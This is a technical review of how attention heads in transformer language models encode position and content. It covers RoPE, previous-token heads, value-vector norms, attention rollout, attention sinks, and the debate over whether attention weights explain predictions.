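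Both scores started high in every layer because an untrained head attends almost evenly. They then moved apart, and accuracy peaked only when the heads had become "pure", with one score high and the other low. The letter model ended up with only symbolic heads. The number model had positional heads in its early layers, which carried out the steps, and symbolic heads in its later layers, which kept the answer in place. The number model learned one-step problems first and longer ones as more positional heads appeared, while the letter model learned all lengths at almost the same time. These results show that heads became pure around the time accuracy peaked, but the researchers did not test whether learning would fail if a head were prevented from becoming pure.

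The RoPE speeds fit the earlier results. In the number model, the average speed, weighted by how much the head used each pair, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers and about 0.005 in the last seven. In the letter model, it was 0.087 in the first layer and at most 0.012 after that.

The follow-up also asks which kind of head copes better with longer texts. It defines a head's discrepancy as the gap between its highest score and the next highest. If the gap is close to zero, the head can't reliably single out the right token. For hand-built heads with one RoPE pair and vectors of length 1, the researchers prove upper bounds for inputs of length n:

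positional head: gap ≤ 2π²/n²

symbolic head: gap ≤ 1 − cos(2π/a − nθ)

Here a is the number of letters in the alphabet and θ is the speed of rotation, which must be slow enough for the second construction to work. The first bound holds because positions correspond to angles on a circle, so the more positions there are, the closer some wrong position's angle must be to the right one. At a length of 100, the positional gap is at most 0.002. With 8 letters and a speed of 0.0027, the symbolic gap can be as large as 0.13, and without rotation it need not shrink at all. Real heads combine many pairs, which can separate positions that a single pair does not, so these numbers do not apply to them directly.

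The trained models still differed in the predicted direction. When the researchers lengthened the sequences with tokens irrelevant to the answer, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, about fifty times the training length. The number model performed poorly with almost any extra length.

They then gave one-step versions of both tasks to three commercial models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of correct answers.

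| Sequence length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers kept only models that solved at least 85% of the letter problems at length 16, but set no such condition for the number task. Two of the three models already failed about half or more of the number problems at length 12, so their poor results at 100 are not due purely to length. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' attention, so the link to positional heads is a guess. GPT 5.4 comes closest to the predicted pattern, since it was nearly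 perfect on both tasks at length 12.

### Position and content in one score

Most heads in a large model follow both position and content. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (Han and Ji, 2025) found that in Llama models the effects of the two on a head's attention scores roughly add up. For each head on a text, Han and Ji approximated every score as the sum of three numbers, one for the distance between the tokens, one for the attending token and one for the attended token. These sums had a correlation of 0.865 with the real scores.

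They then fixed one query and calculated the score each key would get at every possible distance, whether or not its token was actually at that distance. This produced the same grid as L(k, j). One number per distance plus one number per key reproduced the grid with a correlation of 0.947. A more detailed formula, derived from the model's queries and keys, reached 0.959.

Softmax turns such a sum into a product, so a token's weight is proportional to a factor for its position times a factor for its content. This is how the half-and-half head in the first table works. It could also explain the Gemma head that attends to the previous token only when that token is an apostrophe. A token would need both the right position and the right character to outweigh the first token of the text.

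RoPE does not guarantee that attention scores split into a distance term and a content term, because the distance and the angle between query and key enter the same cosine, where position and content could interact in complicated ways. Han and Ji trace the split to a few slowly rotating pairs of dimensions in which the keys are long and point in almost the same direction for every token. The shared direction produces the distance term, and small deviations from it produce the content term. Randomly initialised models do not show this pattern, so it must come from training.

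A correlation of 0.947 leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained, and that tenth may include some heads' most specific behavior. The correlation would also be high if one term were much larger than the other, so it doesn't show that a typical head uses both.

Han and Ji connect the result to language models' tolerance for small changes in word order. They moved tokens by up to five places and tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about scientific papers. Its accuracy was 42.5% on the original texts, 42.3% with 5% of the tokens moved and 37.4% with half of them moved. Shuffling the keys inside every attention layer instead of the text had a similar effect, with accuracies of 42.0% and 35.1% at the same two rates. An additive score would help explain this, because moving a token a short distance changes the position term only a little and leaves the content term unchanged.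 But the questions may not depend much on exact word order.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the word vectors at the input, but the main previous-token heads in GPT-2 small don't seem to rely on matching neighbouring position vectors. In a forum analysis from August 2023, the author replaced the position vectors with averages over groups of ten, so that ten tokens in a row had identical ones. These heads hardly changed, including head 11 in layer 4, the head that Vig and Belinkov had found to vary least from sentence to sentence.

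The heads must get their information about nearby positions from another source, probably the causal mask, which lets early heads with nearly even attention leave a trace of position in their output. The paper *positional kernels of attention heads* also finds a nearly uniform attention pattern in a first-layer head of GPT-2. It isolates the trace of position by giving the model a single word repeated 1,024 times, so the tokens differ only in position.

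Heads such as head 2 in layer 2 find the previous token by using the trace and comparing content. Their scores rise steadily towards later tokens, but the mask blocks everything after the attending token. They also give low scores to tokens whose vectors resemble that of the attending token, which rules out the token itself and leaves the previous token with the highest score. The method fails when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the previous token then gets a low score as well.

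Head 11 in layer 4 works differently. Its scores have a distinct peak at offset −1, the previous token, which gets about a hundred times as much weight as all the others together. Blurring the position trace just before layer 4 did little damage, but doing so just before layer 2 badly disrupted the head there. When the author stopped every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, head 11's pattern broke down too. The author concludes that head 11 combines signals that at least six earlier heads write into the tokens' vectors. The evidence comes largely from comparing maps by eye on a few prompts, so the details are less certain than the role of the earlier layers.

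If changing the position vectors barely affects a head, that is only weak evidence that the head follows content. In *the self hating attention head*, removing the position vectors had almost no effect on head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2, which responds to the semantic category of words. But blurring the position vectors also had little effect on head 11 in layer 4, even though it is the most regular previous-token head in the model.

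### What the swap changes besides order

Urrutia and colleagues define the two behaviours by exchanging the vectors that a head receives, but measure them by rearranging the prompt. Before the first attention layer, the two procedures are almost the same. By layer 12, each token's vector contains information that earlier heads have collected from the tokens before it. Moving a sentence changes which tokens come before it, and therefore changes its vectors. Because the test measures the head together with all the layers below it, attention that does not move with the sentence may mean either that the head follows position or that earlier layers changed the content it would have followed.

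The two procedures can classify the same head in opposite ways. Swapping two words in a text would presumably leave head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 attending to the previous token, so the head would count as positional. But GPT-2 adds position information only at the input, so the head's score depends only on the vectors it receives. If those vectors were swapped instead, its attention would follow them to their new positions, and the head would be symbolic by the formal definition.

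In a model with RoPE, researchers can avoid the side effects by saving the vectors from one run and calculating every L(k, j) from them, as Han and Ji did for their grid. That isolates the head, but the saved vectors may still contain information about their tokens' positions. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* suggests that models may represent a word as "the second name in the sentence", so this information may not be a simple count of tokens. If a head uses such a label, swapping two names would leave its attention on the same position, while inserting an extra word before them would shift it.

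## What attention weights leave out

Swapping tokens can show that a head's attention depends on position, but not how much that attention affects the model's output, because an attention weight is only one of the factors that determine how a token's vector changes.

### Short and long value vectors

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the previous token (offset −1) and 0.1 to the token before that (offset −2). If the two tokens' value vectors have lengths of 0.01 and 1, their contributions have lengths of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The head passes on about eleven times as much from offset −2 as from offset −1, but an offset histogram counts this case under −1.

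To include this factor, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector:

contribution of token j to token i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the double bars mean length, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the format of the token vectors.

They applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia text that Clark and colleagues had studied. Within a typical head, the length of f(x) varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The two measures differed most for special tokens. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

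Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). A previous-token head with a constant weight of 0.9 therefore probably passes on less from "the" than from "dog", although its attention map shows an unbroken line.

An offset histogram can be corrected by using ‖αf(x)‖ instead of α when finding the largest entry or averaging. This matters most in texts with many separators, commas and full stops. But lengths don't include direction, so they don't show when contributions cancel. For example, (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) each have a length of 0.5 but sum to zero.

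### Different weights with the same output

Suppose the value vectors of three neighbouring tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the middle token can attend to all three. If it attends only to its neighbours, with weights (0.5, 0, 0.5), the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it attends only to itself, with weights (0, 1, 0), the output is also 2. The offset histograms for the two cases would have no bar in common, yet the rest of the model receives the same number.

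The difference between the two sets of weights is a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding this to the weights doesn't change their sum, and it doesn't change the output because 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when weights can change without affecting the output. With n tokens and value vectors of d entries, keeping the output fixed puts d equations on the weights, and keeping their sum fixed adds one more. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions. BERT's heads have d = 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions produces another valid set of weights.

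Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and resembles it less as texts get longer. It lacks the large weights that BERT's middle layers give to the separator. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that is a probability distribution.

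However, effective attention is a questionable way to correct an offset histogram. In the example, its largest entry is at offset +1 because the value there is largest, even though neither original set of weights was largest at that offset.

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. The head did compute one particular set of weights from its queries and keys, so the histogram is right about where the attention went. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adopts a stricter definition on which an alternative counts only if the head could actually have produced it. Heads with sharp attention also leave less room for alternatives. If the head in the example gave all its weight to the value 3, no other weights could produce 3, because any other average would be lower. With 64 entries per vector, few value vectors are likely to be exact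 averages of others, so the strongest previous-token heads are probably safe. Heads with nearly even attention are not. (Alternative weights that researchers constructed on purpose became part of the dispute over attention as explanation.)

### When a position no longer stands for its word

Offsets connect positions, but after the input, a position's vector also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how quickly this mixing happens in BERT by measuring how strongly a small change to each input word affects a given vector. A position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total effect after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases. Although most of the influence on a last-layer vector typically came from other words, a trained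 linear map could still identify the original word from 93% of these vectors.

A tall bar at −1 in an upper layer therefore shows attention to the previous position, but the information the head collects there may come from words further away. To trace it back, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout. For each layer, they average the maps of all heads into one table W, mix it with the identity matrix I, and multiply the results from the lowest layer to the highest:

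A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L … A₂ A₁

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention heads to the next layer. Suppose a model with two layers reads "dog bites man", and in both layers every token gives all its attention to the previous one (the first token attends to itself). The second layer's map shows "man" giving a weight of 1 to "bites". Rollout attributes 0.25 of "man" to "dog", 0.5 to "bites" and 0.25 to "man" itself. "Dog" gets 0.5 × 0.5 because its information has to move one step in each layer. "Bites" gets twice as much because its information moves only one step, which can happen in either layer. For "man", the second layer's histogram has a single bar at −1, while rollout spreads the weight over −2, −1 and 0.

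Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation between that change and the attention each word received. Attention flow, their second method, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from a word to the output.

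| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The improvement was much smaller in a pretrained model tested on classifying film reviews, where the last layer's correlations with a gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

Rollout gives the direct path and the attention heads equal shares in every layer. It also ignores the lengths of value vectors, does not allow contributions to cancel, and omits the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what rollout calculates, not for the exact changes in the vectors. Averaging the heads also hides the positional ones, because a previous-token head and a next-token head together look like one head that attends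 to both neighbours. However, rollout can also be run on single heads.

Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that rollout would favour early tokens in a decoder. For example, if every token in GPT-2 gave the first token the 57% that Vig and Belinkov measured on average, each of the 12 layers would move 28.5% of the remaining share to the first token. After the last layer, all the other tokens together would have only 0.715¹², or about 2%.

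### The direct path and the feed-forward networks

Each layer adds the heads' outputs to the token's existing vector. Rollout assumes that the two contribute equally, but attention maps don't show their actual shares. If the vector for "man" has a length of 10 and the heads add a vector of length 0.5, the result is almost the same as before, even if every head gives a weight of 1 to "bites". An offset histogram would have a single bar at −1, although nearly everything in the new vector came from offset 0 by the direct path.

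The direct path can also carry BERT's position vectors to higher layers, so a probe applied to a layer could find a token's position even if no head below that layer had a positional pattern.

The feed-forward network in each layer may or may not use the information that an attention head moves to a position. Suppose a previous-token head writes a = 1 into the vector for "good" if the previous word is "not" and a = 0 otherwise, and b = 1 marks "good" as a positive word. A feed-forward unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) then gives 1 for "not good" and 0 for "very good". The head's attention weights are the same for both phrases, and they would be the same in a model without this unit.

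Adjusting the attention weights cannot make up for what they leave out. Researchers can compare the length of a head's output with that of the vector it is added to, but they have to examine or change the feed-forward networks to find out what those networks do.

Feed-forward networks can also create patterns in the attention maps of later layers. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, followed tokens such as the 1,120th in a long text through a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These tokens behaved normally until layer 22, where the feed-forward network turned their vectors to point in almost the same direction as the first token's vector. From then on they were attention sinks, meaning that they attracted large attention weights.

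### Why heads attend to a token with almost nothing to pass on

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In a decoder, the sink is usually the first token, which receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of some widely used models. BERT's sinks are its special tokens and punctuation.

The most common explanation starts from softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. If the head spread its weight evenly, it would add the average of all the value vectors to the current token's vector, which might disturb that vector for no benefit. If it instead gives 0.95 to a token whose value vector has a length of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.05 among tokens with value vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.06, so the head has little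 effect.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a sink with this function must have a short value vector. If the sink gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and V = 1, the limit is 0.063.

A token can be an attention sink even if its key vector is short. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short, but that its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. Its dot products with those queries are therefore high whatever the later tokens are, as if the head added a constant to the first token's score.

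Changes to the architecture support the softmax explanation. Su and colleagues describe a model whose softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. This change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. In another model, a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero reduced the first token's share from 46.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use such gates, so their raw attention percentages are hard to compare with those of older models.

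The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token. Every later token can attend to the first token, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that attention never mixes other tokens into the first token's vector. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), sinks formed on the first token of small causal models that had no position encodings, even though the training data favored no position. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they stop the tokens' vectors from mixing too much. This fits with the idea of a head that does nothing, since a head that adds nothing to the tokens' vectors doesn't mix them.

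### Sinks that do change the output

The same vertical stripe in a map can also come from a head that adds something substantial. Fesser and colleagues studied attention sinks in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them as tokens. In the large model DINOv2, the sinks fell into two groups. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads added nearly the same vector to every token, which the researchers call broadcasting.

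Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting a sink's short value vector to zero hardly affected the model's final vectors. Blocking attention to the same sink changed them more, presumably because softmax then moved the weight to tokens with longer value vectors. For broadcasting sinks, either intervention had a large effect. But replacing a broadcasting sink's value vector with one from a different image changed little, so most of the broadcast information is the same for every image.

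Language models also depend on being able to attend to a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when a model drops its oldest tokens from memory to save space, its predictions suddenly get much worse once the first few are gone, and that keeping just four of them prevents this. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to identify a text's topic from the vectors at different positions, and the probes did no better than chance at the positions with the most attention. A model's dependence on these tokens therefore doesn't show that they hold information about the text.

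*BOS Summary* (2026), by contrast, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. In a causal decoder, a sink at the first token can't summarize the text because it can't attend to anything after itself, but a later sink could. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a classifier to detect false answers from how much attention sinks receive. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, and the lower-ranked sinks it used were often in the generated answer. The researchers note that this is an association and that they did not test whether the sinks cause the errors.

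An attention sink that passes on the same vector in every text can still provide information about position if its weight falls steadily as the text goes on, as in the 1/t mechanism of decoders without position encodings.

### How a first-token sink resembles sensitivity to position

A previous-token head produces a diagonal line in the attention map, and a sink produces a vertical one. An offset histogram shows this difference less clearly. If every token gives its largest weight to the first token, the second token counts toward offset −1, the third toward −2, and the 101st toward −100, as if it were attending over a long distance.

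In a histogram of offsets, a head that always attends most to the first token can appear to have a slight preference for nearby tokens, even though it has none. Suppose there are 100 texts, half with 10 tokens and half with 20. Leaving out the first token's attention to itself, each offset from −1 to −9 is counted 100 times, because it occurs once in every text, while each offset from −10 to −19 is counted only 50 times, because it occurs only in the longer texts. Vig and Belinkov's attention variability would also be misleading. A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.9 in every sentence has nearly the same attention map each time, so its score would be close to 0, like that of a perfect previous-token head.

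Whether the head is responding to the first position varies between models. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), GPT-2's sink depends on what the first feed-forward network does to the position vector, together with a constant in the queries and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink.

Llama models put a special start token at the beginning of each text, so an attention sink there could come from the token or from its position. Ruscio and colleagues moved the start token to position 8 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and the sink moved with it. Putting a random uncommon token in the first position suppressed the sink there. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a different result for Llama 2 7B. When the start token was exchanged with the 16th token, sink strength, measured from 0 to 1, rose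 from 0.0001 to 0.76 at position 16 but fell only from 0.93 to 0.92 at the first position. In that model, either the token or the position can create a sink. The two studies used different models and replacement tokens, which may explain the disagreement.

Training also affects which token becomes the attention sink. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), researchers inserted a fixed token into every training text. It replaced the first token as the sink when they inserted it near the beginning, but not when they inserted it about 16 tokens in or later.

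In each of these cases, the sink does not show that a model registers the order of the words that follow. If a start token precedes "dog bites man", each of the three words may give it a weight of 0.9, and those weights may stay the same when "dog" and "man" are swapped.

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights, but this can make an inactive head look like a previous-token head. The table adds value vectors to the earlier example of a head that gives the first token a weight of 0.90.

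| Attended token | Weight | Length of value vector | Contribution | Share without the sink | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | – | 15% |
| Previous token | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 | 80% | 68% |
| Another token | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 20% | 17% |

After rescaling, the previous token has the same share as in a head with no sink that gives it a weight of 0.8, but the head in the table passes on only a tenth as much from that token. The contributions show this difference, so they are better for a histogram unless they are rescaled to percentages.

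Leaving out the first token doesn't remove sinks at other positions. Wong and colleagues found middle-layer sinks in several Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1. These sinks can appear at any position and last for between 2 and 22 layers. To find them, the researchers looked for tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the first token. In long texts, a single such sink has little effect on the mean weight at a fixed offset. If every later token in a text of 6,000 tokens gives the sink a weight of 0.5, only one of those tokens is at any given offset from it, so the sink adds less than 0.0001 to the mean. In a text of 20 tokens, it would add about 0.03.

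### Removing a sink from the map

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attention map can change greatly while the answers stay the same. The study covered ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In many of them, a few image patches unrelated to the question received much of the attention. The keys of these patches pointed in the same direction as the key of the sink in the text. When the researchers gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

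They then edited the sinks' keys to remove their pull on attention, leaving the queries and value vectors unchanged. In the four models with strong image sinks and no limit on how far back tokens can attend, the sinks' attention went back to the text sink. Before the edit, the patch with the most attention was never in the part of the image the question was about. Afterwards, it was there in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Yet accuracy shifted by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. At the layer where they were strongest, the sinks had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

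The relevant patches ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked them, not because they had gained any attention. If someone removed a sink from a text model, an offset histogram that counts the largest weight for each token could change just as abruptly, with little change in the model's predictions.

Gemma-4 was the exception. Most of its layers can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, so the question tokens often can't attend to the text sink, and image patches serve as sinks instead. After the same edit, these patches still received most of their original attention, but the model's output changed much more. Their value vectors were of ordinary length, which the attention map did not show.

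## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Zhang and colleagues' edits to attention sinks changed which image patches ranked first but hardly changed the answers. A similar finding in text models started a dispute in 2019. At the time, many researchers highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reason for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified.

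### Two requirements for a faithful explanation

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. If different weights produced the same prediction, they would explain it equally well, and nobody could say that the model made it because it attended to certain words.

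The models in this study were recurrent networks with attention, not transformers. A recurrent encoder read each text forwards and backwards and produced one vector, called a hidden state, for each position. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight, and the prediction depended on the weighted average. Each text therefore had one row of weights instead of a full map. Jain and Wallace trained these models on seven datasets for classification (such as film reviews and hospital records), four for question answering and one for inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

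Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If attention ranks three words A, B, C and the gradient ranks them B, A, C, two of the three pairs agree and τ is 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

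Jain and Wallace also trained a simpler encoder that processes each word by itself and so ignores word order. The table shows the average τ for some of the datasets, with a range where the average differed between classes.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out | Word-by-word encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
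| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records (Diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across all the datasets, the correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and between 0.48 and 0.84 for the word-by-word encoder.

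Low correlations could be partly noise, because a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is more or less arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, except on the inference task. Noise should have lowered all the correlations by a similar amount.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

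The difference between the two encoders follows from how they use context. Suppose the prediction depends on θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …), where h₁ is the first hidden state, α₁ is its attention weight and θ holds the weights of the output layer. With the attention weights fixed, a small change to word t has the effect

effect of word t = Σₛ αₛ (θ · change in hₛ)

In the word-by-word encoder, changing word t changes only hₜ, so the sum reduces to αₜ (θ · change in hₜ). The attention weight is therefore a factor in the gradient, which by itself produces some correlation between the two. In the recurrent encoder, changing one word can change every hidden state. If a recurrent model reads "not good" and gives 0.9 of its attention to the position of "good", "not" can still decide the prediction, because the hidden state at "good" contains information about the word before it.

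Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing of context caused the low correlations. The comparison is imperfect because the simpler encoder did much worse at question answering, which is where its highest correlation, 0.84, comes from. But the gap also appears in the classification tasks, where both encoders performed about equally well.

Transformers also mix context into each word's representation, as Brunner and colleagues' measurements in BERT showed. Above the first layer, a large weight at offset −1 therefore falls on a mixture of the previous word and its context.

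### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace first tested whether different attention weights would change a model's prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and left the hidden states unchanged. In one negative film review, where the word "waste" had received much of the attention, shuffling changed the predicted probability of a positive review by a median of only 0.006.

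They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different positions. In many texts, they found alternatives with a divergence close to the maximum. For the film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and still get a predicted probability of 0.01. The main exception was the hospital records of diabetic patients, where changing the weights often changed the prediction, probably because a few words in each record strongly indicate the diagnosis.

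In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) explain why the weights often matter so little. The score that the model converts to a probability is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce alone. Suppose the three hidden states of a short text would produce scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9. Whatever the weights, the average is between 1.9 and 2.2, so the probability is between 0.87 and 0.90. If the scores were 0, 0 and 2.5, the probability would be 0.88 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, but 0.56 with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

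Ordinary recurrent classifiers were closer to the first case. On a dataset of news articles, a single hidden state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89. Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word, and the average fell to 0.62. The table shows the models' F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, in percent, and how many points they fell when the attention weights were shuffled.

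| Dataset | Ordinary model | Loss when shuffled | Model with penalty | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb film reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |

With the penalty, the models performed about as well as before but depended much more on their attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder see this as making the weights more faithful. The weights do matter more, but a large drop in performance after shuffling them doesn't prove that the most attended words are the ones the model relied on. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful weight as one that falls on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility.

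In a preliminary experiment, they added layers to the ordinary encoder. On 20 Newsgroups, the loss from shuffling fell from 14.1 points with one layer to 5.6 with two and zero with three.

### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the low correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and the rest of the model learns to work with them. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, and that attention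 provides one of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using recurrent models and six of the classification datasets. First, they gave every position the same attention weight to check whether each task needed attention. On the two news datasets, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two was 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations, so those correlations are weak evidence about models that do need attention. However, the correlations were also low for the CNN questions, which Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test.

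Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied little for SST but a lot for hospital records without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these records less remarkable.

The third test used a simple model that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from another model. If the recurrent model's weights contain information about which words matter, they should help the simple model. The fourth test replaced the search for alternative weights with a single trained adversary, a recurrent model that learned to copy the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's.

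The table shows the F1 scores for the four remaining datasets. All the adversaries in it had the same training setting.

| Dataset | Recurrent model | Recurrent model, even weights | Adversary | Simple model, even weights | Simple model, original weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
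| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

Adversarial models could be trained, so even a properly trained model can make similar predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb, the adversary performed as well as the original model, although its weights diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average. But for a given change in the predictions, training could not shift the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had shifted them by hand. On Diabetes, an adversary with a similarly large divergence lost accuracy, and only one with a smaller divergence of 0.409 kept an F1 of 0.775.

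The original weights helped the simple model on every dataset, and helped it more than weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter for the task. Anemia is the exception, which they attribute to its imbalanced data and a few highly predictive words.

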